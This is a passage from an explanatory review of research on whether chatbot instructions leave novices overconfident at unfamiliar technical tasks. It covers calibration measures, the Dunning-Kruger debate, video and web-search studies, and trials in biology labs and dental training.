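# Do answers from AI chatbots give non-experts unwarranted confidence in unfamiliar technical tasks?

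## What makes confidence unwarranted, and how it is measured

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help with practical tasks they have never learned to do, like replacing a tap, writing a script, following a laboratory protocol or deciding whether a rash needs a doctor. The chatbot breaks the task into steps and answers follow-up questions. A non-expert, or novice, is someone with little or no training or practice in the task at hand, however skilled they are at other things. Psychologists were measuring how well people judge their own knowledge decades before chatbots existed, and most of the terms and formulas in current studies of chatbot users come from that research.

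Confidence is unwarranted when it exceeds what a person can actually do. Suppose someone who has never replaced a tap gives themselves a 20% chance of managing it, then gets clear, correct instructions and raises that to 60%. The instructions really have improved their odds, so some increase in confidence is warranted. To tell whether confidence has risen too far, researchers need to measure both how confident people are and how well they do the task. A survey in which users say that a chatbot made them feel more capable doesn't measure how well they did.

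### Confident of what?

Studies of chatbot users ask about confidence in at least three senses, and often mix them.

One judgement is that the chatbot's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The fair benchmark for this judgement is the chatbot's accuracy, so the person's own skill need not be considered.

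A novice who says "I will succeed with this help" is predicting how they and the chatbot will perform together. The attempt can fail even when the instructions are faultless, because the novice closes the wrong valve or strips a thread. It can also succeed despite a bad instruction, if the novice spots the error and works around it. This kind of confidence should therefore be compared with aided performance, meaning how well the person does the task with the chatbot's help.

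The belief "I now have the skill" is about what a person can do alone, so it must be compared with their unaided performance, preferably after some time has passed. Researchers often measure this belief as perceived ability, a person's own rating of how well they can do a task. These ratings are hard to check because a 6 on a seven-point scale can't be judged too high or too low until the scale is tied to a score or a success rate.

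One kind of confidence is poor evidence of another. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 clinical studies, distinguishes confidence in a choice already made from predictions of what one will be able to recall later, and warns against using them interchangeably. The two draw on different mental resources.

Before chatbots, the distinction between aided and unaided ability mattered less, because a novice's work usually looked like a novice's. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a synthesis of other people's experiments, Koch (2026) argues that a novice can now produce work that looks expert because the system supplies part of the competence. Two people may hand in identical work but differ greatly in whether they could find an error in it or redo it alone. If both judge their own ability by the work, one of them will misjudge it badly.

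### Overestimation

Overestimation is a person's estimate of their result minus the actual result. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, gives the example of a student who thinks they got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three, an overestimate of two. Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation from thinking oneself better than other people and from being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers call all three overconfidence, but they don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score while mistakenly believing that they did worse than everyone else.

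Their explanation needs no vanity. After a task, people have only a vague impression of how it went, so they blend that impression with what they expected beforehand:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the impression is less reliable. For illustration, suppose w is one half and everyone expected to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz. If people's impressions are accurate on average, those who score 2 will estimate 3.5 on average, and those who score 9 will estimate 7. Low scorers therefore overestimate their scores and high scorers underestimate theirs, even though everyone is reasoning sensibly.

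A first attempt at a technical job is usually hard, so novices are likely to overestimate their results with any kind of instructions, or with none. Showing that a chatbot caused the overestimation therefore requires a comparison group that uses a manual, a video or no help. The theory also implies that when a chatbot makes a hard job easy, users should overestimate the aided result less, so greater overestimation among chatbot users would need some further explanation.

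### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the person is right. Somebody who is well calibrated is right on 75% of the occasions when they say "75% sure". Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, explained the idea to their subjects by comparing it to a thermometer, which should mean the same thing every time it reads 32°F. They also gave some of them two made-up respondents, Paul and Baruch, who each answered 100 two-choice questions:

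| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Paul: right | Baruch: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Paul and Baruch know the same amount. Paul is perfectly calibrated, but Baruch is underconfident when he says he is guessing and overconfident when he says he is certain.

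The usual way to put a number on this is the expected calibration error, which *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The researcher sorts the judgements into bands by stated confidence, then compares the share of judgements in each band that were right with their average stated confidence. Expected calibration error is the average size of this gap across the bands, weighted by the number of judgements in each. It is zero when average confidence matches accuracy in every band.

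Paul's error is 0. Baruch's is 0.12 because he is off by 10 points on 30 answers, by 20 points on 10, and so on down the table. But Baruch's *average* confidence is 72%, and he got 72% right, so he doesn't overestimate himself on the test as a whole. His overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom cancel out. The formula ignores direction, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, so a reader who sees only a large calibration error can't tell whether people were too sure or not sure enough.

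A calibration curve shows whether people are overconfident or underconfident. It plots stated confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, since people were right less often than they said they would be, and points above it mean underconfidence. In 1981, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 71 people 200 general-knowledge questions to answer with pencil and paper and no help. All but five were at least somewhat overconfident, and the average excess was 10 percentage points. Answers that people marked as certain were wrong between 16% and 19% of the time. Explaining probability and calibration to them at length made no difference, so misunderstanding the scale was probably not the problem. These results give a baseline for overconfidence without a chatbot.

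Discrimination is the separate ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. One simple measure, used in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. The difference is about 17 points for Paul and about 7 for Baruch. Another measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one got the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judging a chatbot's ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities inside the models scored about 0.75 or a little higher.

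A person can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If a novice says "70% sure" of every step a chatbot suggests, and 70% of the steps are right, the novice is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which steps to double-check. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often confuse the two, and that some popular correlation measures change with how readily a person reports high confidence. They add that the same person will seem to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one, and that someone who is purely guessing can't discriminate at all, because they are right only by chance. If a chatbot makes a task easier, people may therefore seem more self-aware when their self-awareness hasn't changed.

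Discrimination is probably more useful to a novice than calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a related point about AI systems, that calibration can often be fixed afterward by adjusting the stated confidence. If a system's confidence is always ten points too high, subtracting ten points corrects it. But this kind of adjustment can't separate right answers from wrong ones given with the same confidence.

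### The tap, with invented numbers

Suppose 100 novices each have to replace a tap. All the figures here are invented.

| Situation | Expect to succeed | Succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, no chatbot | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| With a chatbot | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| A month later, no chatbot | 65 | 25 | 40 |

With the chatbot, 40 more people expect to succeed and 35 more do. Nearly all the added confidence is warranted, and the gap between the number who expect to succeed and the number who do grows only from 10 to 15. Someone who measured only aided performance could reasonably conclude that the chatbot helps people succeed and makes them slightly more overconfident.

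A month later, expectations have barely dropped, but only 25 people can do the job alone, five more than at the start. The gap between expectation and unaided ability is therefore 40, a much worse result. The people and the chatbot are the same, so whether the confidence counts as unwarranted depends on whether ability is measured with or without the chatbot.

Someone who will always have the chatbot available can reasonably plan around the 15. The 40 matters when the chatbot is unavailable, or when it gets a step wrong and the person's own knowledge is the only check on it. The 40 would count against chatbots in particular only if people who had used a printed manual did better a month later.

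The totals also don't measure discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates those who succeed from those who fail. In the chatbot row, 70 people expected to succeed and 55 did, but these need not be the same people. The gap is 15 either way, but the number of people who were confident and wrong could be anywhere from 15, if everyone who succeeded had expected to, to 45, if the two groups overlapped as little as the numbers allow.

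### What people go by when they judge themselves

A famous finding suggests that people with little skill, which includes novices, are the worst judges of their own performance. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students in the bottom quarter on a logic test, who scored around the 12th percentile, placed themselves on average at the 68th. They explained this pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, by arguing that recognising a bad answer takes the same knowledge as producing a good one. Critics reply that arithmetic alone produces the pattern. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, observe that if nobody had any insight and everyone rated themselves 3 or 4 out of 5, the weakest would still overestimate themselves most. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A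 Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reproduced the curve for 665 students in Moscow from little more than the fact that marks stop at 0 and 100, so that a very weak student can hardly guess too low. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes work by an economist and a management scholar who corrected for luck in the test scores and found that the *most* able were the most overconfident. However, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, ran two replications with about 4,000 people each, and the data favoured a model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether a given answer was right. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, found something similar among 151 people solving visual puzzles, but in their analysis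 it did not cause the overestimation, and the weaker solvers were appropriately less confident in their answers. Weak performers are probably worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but researchers disagree about whether that explains their inflated estimates. It is unclear how far any of this applies to people working with a chatbot, since Koch reports that the pattern flattened or vanished when Fernandes and colleagues gave people one for law-school test questions.

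People cannot observe their own understanding directly, so they judge it from cues such as familiarity. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* is about people who rely too much on their general familiarity with a subject when they predict what they will remember about it.

Another cue is fluency, the ease with which information is read or watched. An instruction to tighten a nut "a quarter turn past hand-tight" is easy to read even for someone who doesn't know what hand-tight feels like, and they discover that gap only when they try to tighten the nut. Fluency has some value as a cue, because muddled instructions are hard both to read and to follow. It misleads when the ease comes from the writer's skill and readers attribute it to their own understanding.

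Koch suggests that people reading a chatbot's explanation can't easily tell whether they understood it or just found it smooth to read. The idea is plausible, but the evidence offered for it is indirect. It comes largely from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants in that study rated the chatbot's answers, not their own understanding of the subject or their chance of putting it to use. Fluent explanations also aren't unique to chatbots, since well-edited repair videos offer them too.

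## What manuals, videos and web searches do to confidence

Manuals, videos and web pages can also leave people thinking they are better at a practical task than they are. Most people's alternative to a chatbot is probably a video. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, asked 500 people online how they would learn a new skill. About 63% said they would first watch someone do it, and 24% said they would first read instructions. Asked which method works best, 72% chose watching and 12% chose reading.

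### Watching the same clip twenty times

Kardas and O'Brien then ran six experiments on how watching affects people's view of their own ability. In the first, 1,003 people rated their chance of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes in a single attempt with no practice. Before rating themselves, some watched a video of a man doing the trick, some read step-by-step instructions, and the rest waited at a loading screen. Each lasted either 5 or 60 seconds. The long video showed the same short clip 20 times. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 means no chance and 7 means certain success.

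| Before the rating | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 3.12 | 3.91 |
| Reading | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Waiting | 2.53 | 2.51 |

Watching twenty times raised the rating by 0.8 points compared with watching once. Reading for a minute didn't raise it significantly compared with reading for 5 seconds, although a rise of nearly half a point can't be ruled out. People who read for a minute felt they had received about as much information as people who watched for a minute, so feeling less informed doesn't explain the difference.

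People who read written instructions rated their ability about half a point higher than people who had only waited, and watching the video once had much the same effect. Only repeated viewing raised confidence more than reading did. Nobody in this experiment attempted the trick, so it measured only perceived ability.

The next three experiments did measure performance. In one, 193 people watched a three-second clip of a dart hitting the bull's-eye, then half predicted their score with one dart and the other half threw one. In another, 100 people watched a moonwalk, predicted how outside judges would rate their own attempt, and then danced for the camera. In the third, 270 people watched someone play a computer game in which players trace a maze on a track pad with the directions reversed, predicted their own score, and then played once.

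| Task and scale | One viewing: predicted | One viewing: actual | Twenty viewings: predicted | Twenty viewings: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0–100 points) | 34.2 | 26.8 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (1–10) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100%) | 56.4 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 49.2 |

Predictions rose in all three experiments, but performance did not improve in any. Overestimation went from 7 points to 22 in darts and from 8 to 19 in the game. Dancers who had watched the clip once predicted their scores about correctly, while those who had watched it 20 times overestimated theirs by more than a point. After a single attempt, 58% of the dancers who had watched 20 times said they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched once.

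These results are strong evidence that repeated watching causes overconfidence, but they are a poor guide to how much a typical how-to video misleads people. Everybody saw the clip at least once, so the experiments can't show whether the first viewing helps. The clips also showed a skilled performance without explaining it, whereas someone replacing a tap usually watches a longer video in which a plumber talks through the job. In *Watching Others Makes People Overconfident in their Own Abilities*, a news release about the work from the Association for Psychological Science, Kardas extends the warning to people who look up tips before a home repair. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the six experiments involved a repair.

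### Seeing the steps without feeling them

Kardas and O'Brien's explanation is that viewers learn what the steps look like but don't allow enough for how the steps feel, which they can't see. They tested the first half of this explanation on 400 people with two versions of the tablecloth video, one showing the performer and the other using the same footage cropped so that viewers saw the cloth come away but not the man's hands. With the performer in view, 20 viewings raised people's ratings of how much they had learned from 2.15 to 2.95 on a seven-point scale. With him cropped out, the same number of viewings barely changed the ratings (1.83 to 2.07). Apparently, people have to be able to follow the actions before repeatedly watching someone succeed makes them feel they have learned much more.

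Briefly handling the equipment can lower people's sense of how much they learned by watching. In one experiment, 145 visitors to a Chicago museum watched a man juggle three bowling pins 20 times in a row and rated what they had learned. Each then spent a minute on one of three tasks. Those who held the pins without juggling them lowered their rating from 3.06 to 2.23. Ratings hardly changed among those who wrote a step-by-step explanation of the juggling (2.74 to 2.69) or read the pins' weight and dimensions (2.92 to 2.79).

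The visitors had little confidence to begin with, though, rating their juggling ability below 2 out of 7 before they touched the pins. Holding the pins lowered their ratings, but since nobody actually juggled, the experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate.

### Landing a plane

Most people know that flying a plane takes long training, so they should be less prone to this kind of mistake. Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022, *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence they can perform a highly complex skill*) asked 198 people who had never flown a plane to imagine having to land a small commuter plane because its pilot was incapacitated. About half of them first watched a silent video, just under four minutes long, of a landing filmed from behind the pilots. It didn't show what the pilots' hands were doing, and a retired airline pilot who had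 trained others judged it "100% useless" as instruction.

The video raised average confidence in landing "without dying" from 29 to 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, and in landing as well as a pilot could from 16 to 25. Viewers and non-viewers rated the expertise needed to land a plane almost equally high, so the video made people more confident without persuading them that flying is easy.

This study measured only confidence. Jordan and colleagues compared the ratings with an experienced pilot's estimate that a novice would have a 10–15% chance of surviving, and even people who had not seen the video gave ratings well above that. The comparison is loose, since 29 on a scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident" isn't the same as a 29% chance.

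In a second experiment, with 582 people, the video again raised confidence in surviving, from 29 to 39, when the question about survival came first. When people first had to say whether they could land the plane as well as a pilot, the video made no difference to either answer. Jordan and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but it makes sense that a comparison with a pilot would remind people of what they lack. The result also means that the size of such an effect can depend heavily on how researchers word and order the questions.

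In *Semantic Context Produces Overconfidence in One's Ability to Perform Highly Specialised Skills*, a thesis with 11 experiments and 3,529 subjects, Jordan (2022) reports a similar effect with language. People who watched a Danish clip with English subtitles thought they would cope better with Danish in new situations than people who watched it without subtitles. The subtitles made the clip easier to follow, and viewers mistook that ease for an ability to understand Danish unaided.

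### When instructions work

Good instructions can also improve performance. In *Does an instructional video as a stand-alone tool promote the acquisition...*, Ott, Demare and colleagues (2024) taught final-year medical students to put a needle into the bone of the upper arm, an emergency route for drugs and fluids. One group watched a ten-minute video, while the other spent ten minutes practising alone with the needle driver and an artificial bone. Raters who didn't know which group each student was in scored the attempts out of 20. The video group averaged 14.8 and the practice group 7.7.

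The comparison favours the video, because the students who practised had no instructions. The students also weren't complete novices, as they'd had a short lesson a year earlier on using the same device in the shin. Still, one viewing clearly taught them something. It probably helped here, when 20 viewings of a dart throw did not, because much of this task is knowing what to do and in what order, which a video can show in a single viewing. Throwing a dart depends almost entirely on touch. In a second study with 60 students, those who watched the video and practised straight afterwards averaged 16.5, as did those who practised first and then watched it.

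*The Impact of Manuscript Learning vs. Video Learning on a Surgeon's Confidence* (Reck-Burneo, Dingemans and colleagues, 2018) compared 101 paediatric surgeons and trainees who were randomly assigned to read a paper or watch a video about an operation for two rare bowel malformations. The study measured only their confidence, which rose on average from about 6.5 out of 10 to nearly 8 in both groups. Among trainees, it rose from 5.5 to 6.8 with the paper and from 5.2 to 6.6 with the video, though only the video group's increase was statistically significant. Among people who had never performed the operation, it rose from 3.9 to 6.2 after reading.

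That jump may partly reflect who stayed in the study, because the figure before reading comes from 25 people and the figure afterwards from only 14. The more confident readers may have been more likely to finish. The trial also had no group without instruction for comparison. Still, it makes it hard to argue that only video raises confidence. These readers had years of surgical training to help them picture the steps, which a novice with a plumbing manual lacks.

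Even a helpful video can leave people doing a task less well than they could, without their noticing. Videos often show a different model of the part, a different workspace or a different angle from the viewer's own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible*, had novices apply a tourniquet and a pressure dressing, make a pinwheel sandwich and bake a cake in a mug. In their first study, 16 people did each task with a popular internet video and with a video filmed in the same workspace, using the same objects, from the viewer's own angle. Experts scored the quality of the work about 11% higher with the matched video. The participants could tell the difference and mostly preferred the matched video.

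In the second study, 40 people each saw one kind of video, either fully matched or different in one respect: the objects, their starting arrangement, the surroundings or the camera angle. Quality was 4.5% to 9.8% lower with the mismatched videos, and the drop was statistically significant for the starting arrangement and the surroundings. Yet people who used the mismatched videos were about as satisfied with their performance as those who used the matched one. When told afterwards that the surroundings had differed, one of them replied, "Oh, I didn't even notice that."

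Li and colleagues acknowledge that with eight people per group, they could easily have missed a real difference in the ratings. They also asked people how satisfied they were, not what score they expected, so the study doesn't measure overestimation directly. The experts graded how well people followed the steps, which doesn't fully show whether the tourniquet would have stopped the bleeding. The study is still a useful warning about satisfaction ratings, because people who have used only one set of instructions have nothing to compare it with.

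### Searching the web

Web search seems to affect confidence differently, since it can make people more confident even about subjects they never looked up. The best-known evidence is a set of nine experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015). In Fisher's account for a general audience, half the participants searched online for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while the other half received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The searchers rated themselves higher, even in follow-up experiments where the search found nothing useful. Fisher concludes that people treat information they can look up as knowledge they already have.

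These experiments measured self-rated knowledge and never scored an explanation. That matters less than usual here, because both groups had seen the same information and the later topics were unrelated to it, so the searchers had no obvious reason to know more. At least one group must have misjudged itself, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the searchers rated themselves too high or the others rated themselves too low.

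Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the basic result in four experiments that compared people who searched for explanations with people who only read them. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments, adds that the effect depends on which cues the search environment offers, so looking things up does not automatically produce it.

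The effect looks small when researchers score the answers. In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) had 166 people write answers to questions like "Why does Swiss cheese have holes?", some with the internet and some without. People rated their confidence in giving a good answer, and two raters scored the answers, both on roughly seven-point scales. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 of a point with the internet and 0.25 without it. After writing, the figures were 0.55 and 0.25. Both differences are significant only on the more lenient one-sided test. Showing people the marking scheme reduced overestimation, so some of it probably arose because they and the raters had different ideas of what counts as a good answer.

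Mattes and Pieschl measured how much people overestimated answers they had written with internet access. The evidence on unaided performance is more worrying. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Adrian Ward in which people took one test either with Google or from memory, then a second test without Google. Those who had used Google expected to do better on the second test than the others, but they did no better. *Information without knowledge*, by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, reports five experiments in which people prepared for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers learned less but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

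### What to expect from a chatbot's written steps

If a chatbot's instructions affect novices the way the written instructions for the tablecloth trick did, reading them should raise confidence modestly, about as much as watching a video once, and rereading them should add little. Chatbot users should then overestimate their ability no more than people who read a manual. If they overestimate it more, something besides the written steps must contribute.

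This prediction is based on one set of instructions that people saw for a minute at most, and a chatbot's answer can be much more detailed. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that very vivid written tutorials might have the same effect as video. A chatbot can describe the novice's own tap, answer a question about the washer and explain what each turn of the wrench should do, which makes the job easier to picture. The surgeons also became more confident after reading a full paper, which suggests that text can raise confidence more than the tablecloth experiment implies.

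Research on web search supports two different predictions about chatbots. A chatbot user types a question, as a web searcher does, but gets a finished explanation, as the comparison groups did in both sets of experiments by Fisher and colleagues. If the extra confidence comes from asking a question and getting a quick answer, chatbot users should have it too. If it comes from looking through pages and finding the answer oneself, chatbot users should have less of it than web searchers, and may even remember more. Settling this would require testing chatbots and web search side by side.

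Written steps should improve performance most when success depends on knowing the right parts and the right order, and least when it depends on touch. Video will probably keep an advantage for jobs that people need to see, and novices in one laboratory trial rated YouTube above any chatbot. A chatbot could avoid some of the losses that Li and colleagues measured, because it can fit its steps to the user's equipment. But if the steps are for the wrong type of valve, a novice may well not notice. Overestimation should be greatest while the novice is reading and start to shrink once they try the job and the nut won't turn.

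## Chatbots compared with web pages, manuals and videos

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which novices each use a chatbot, a manual or a video to learn a hands-on skill, estimate how likely they are to succeed, and then try it. Such a trial would be the most direct test of whether chatbots mislead novices more than other instructions do. Several research teams have compared chatbots with other sources on practical tasks, but most measured only how well people did or only how they felt about it. The few that measured both didn't compare each person's confidence with that person's result.

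It also matters whether people got the chatbot in addition to the other source or instead of it. Someone with both can go back to YouTube when the chatbot's advice doesn't work, but someone with only the chatbot misses whatever the web pages or the video would have taught them. The second kind of comparison is therefore a tougher test of the chatbot.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The longest of these trials took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research organisation. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject.

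The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any chatbot from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, all since superseded, and they ran without their usual safety classifiers. The internet-only group could watch YouTube and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask a person for help. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using chatbots before being assigned to a group.

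The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, though with harmless materials. They had goals but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users and five of the 76 people in the internet group did so. The table gives success rates, some of them calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report. P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to chatbots if chatbots made no difference.

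| Task | Internet only | Internet and chatbots | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

Chatbots probably helped people grow cells. The difference in success rates just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but chatbot users also succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts rather than four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of chatbot users succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This last comparison is weaker than it looks because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, who may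 have differed between the groups.

Chatbot users also got further through tasks that they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the final one of assembling DNA, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet-only group had got that far. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that a chatbot user is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone with the internet alone. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the data don't rule out a small harm or a doubling.

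So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with chatbots. In a companion study, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. They were too optimistic about novices in general, but their bigger mistake was one that beginners also make, overestimating how much chatbots would help. They expected chatbots to more than double the completion rate.

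### How people's faith in chatbots changed

Hong and colleagues also asked participants to rate their performance, effort and frustration each day on a standard workload questionnaire. In the first week, self-rated performance averaged 5.8 in the chatbot group and 5.0 in the internet group. By the eighth week, the averages had dropped to 5.1 and 4.5.

Hong and colleagues describe the two groups' ratings as similar, but they may have differed in the first week, when the gap of 0.8 between groups of about 75 people was larger than chance would usually produce. The gap is also hard to interpret because the published table doesn't show which end of the scale is good, and in the questionnaire's standard form a high number means *poor* performance. If high numbers mean success, chatbot users felt more successful in a week when they were ahead. Half of them passed the first task within about two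 days, compared with three in the internet group. If high numbers mean failure, chatbot users felt less successful despite doing better. Neither reading suggests that chatbots made people feel more capable than they were.

At the end, both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, even though the chatbot group sent an average of 23 prompts a day per person and spent more time with chatbots than with any single website. The count favours YouTube a little, because Hong and colleagues compared it with each chatbot separately, and people who liked chatbots had several to choose from. Still, it makes sense that people would rather watch someone handle cells than read about it.

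In weeks 2 and 8, participants answered questions about their confidence in succeeding, their speed and the number of attempts they would need. The clearest change over those six weeks was in how helpful they thought chatbots were. By week 8, chatbot users believed less strongly that the chatbots were helping them, while the internet group believed more strongly that chatbots *would have* helped.

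Failed attempts probably explain much of the fall. A novice can feel ready after reading a fluent set of instructions, but when the cells die, the novice can see that something went wrong. Kardas and O'Brien's dancers had a similar experience after one attempt at the moonwalk, and the laboratory novices had eight weeks of such experience. People who only answer written biology problems don't get this kind of feedback.

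There are other explanations. The work changed over the eight weeks, and chatbots were worse at some of the later tasks. They could explain how to grow cells step by step, but they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants may have judged the chatbots accurately both times, as useful early on and less so later. They may also have ended up underrating the chatbots, which seem to have helped modestly overall. Hong and colleagues didn't compare each person's beliefs with how much that person benefited, so the trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

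The internet group failed about as often as the chatbot users did, yet its faith in chatbots grew, and the failures seem to have been the reason. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that failure makes people more realistic. People apparently learned something useful only about the tool they were using. If so, feedback will correct a novice's confidence in a chatbot only when the novice has acted on its advice and can see the result.

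Even then, the feedback may be hard to use, because a novice whose cells die can't tell from that alone whether the advice was wrong or they followed it badly. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or work out what to ask next. People who used the chatbots more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

One result looks more like unwarranted confidence. For the DNA task, chatbot users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they didn't get to the right materials any sooner. A ready-made list from a chatbot may have persuaded them that they knew what they needed. But the laboratory allowed unlimited attempts, so guessing early had little downside and may have been a sensible way to learn. It would be riskier in a task such as plumbing, where a wrong cut is hard to undo.

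### A tutor alongside a video

In a trial with dental students, scores and confidence rose together. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education*, randomly assigned 187 students at a Chinese university to learn a dental operation from videos alone or from videos plus ChatGPT-3.5. The model was free and already old at the time. For a week, the ChatGPT group could ask it questions and check their understanding of the procedure. Both groups then performed the operation in a virtual-reality simulator, which scored them automatically.

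| Average score | Video only | Video and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 65.5 | 73.1 |
| Weaker at picturing objects in space | 55.4 | 70.2 |
| Stronger at picturing objects in space | 73.9 | 76.6 |

Students who had scored below the median on a test of mentally rotating objects got most of the benefit. For the others, the difference was small enough to be chance. This is slightly odd, since the chatbot explained things in text. The explanations may have helped these students make sense of what they had seen in the video but couldn't picture from another angle.

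Huang and colleagues measured self-efficacy (perceived ability) with five statements that students rated on a five-point agreement scale. The groups started with similar scores, and the ChatGPT group scored higher at the end (P = 0.04). By a rough conversion to standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, the ChatGPT group's advantage was about two-thirds of a standard deviation on the simulator test but only about a third in self-efficacy. The group's extra confidence therefore doesn't seem out of proportion to its better performance, although a five-item questionnaire is a crude measure and may have missed part of the difference.

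These are group averages, so the students who gained the most confidence may not have been the ones who improved. Huang and colleagues could have checked this by asking each student to predict their score before the test. The students may also have had a fair idea of how they had done by the time they filled in the final questionnaire.

The trial gave the comparison group no extra help, so a textbook or an additional hour of practice might have done as much as ChatGPT. Its advantage over most research on chatbots is that the students used ChatGPT while they were learning, so their simulator scores probably reflect what they could do without it, at least in the short run.

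An old model clearly helped here, while much better ones made little difference in the Active Site trial. One reason is that the tasks were very different. The dental students had to learn a single operation and had 15 minutes to perform it on the simulator, whereas the laboratory novices had to work out for themselves which materials to use and in what order to do things. The students were also in the fourth or fifth year of a dental degree. They weren't experts in the operation, averaging only about 42 out of 100 on a theory test beforehand, but they knew enough dentistry to ask a sensible question and perhaps to notice a silly answer. Someone with no training can't count on the same benefit.

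### Instead of a web search

People who learn from a chatbot instead of a web search seem to feel they have learned less. In 2025 Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two marketing professors, published seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In most of the experiments, participants had to learn about a practical topic and then write advice for a friend, as Melumad explains in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*.

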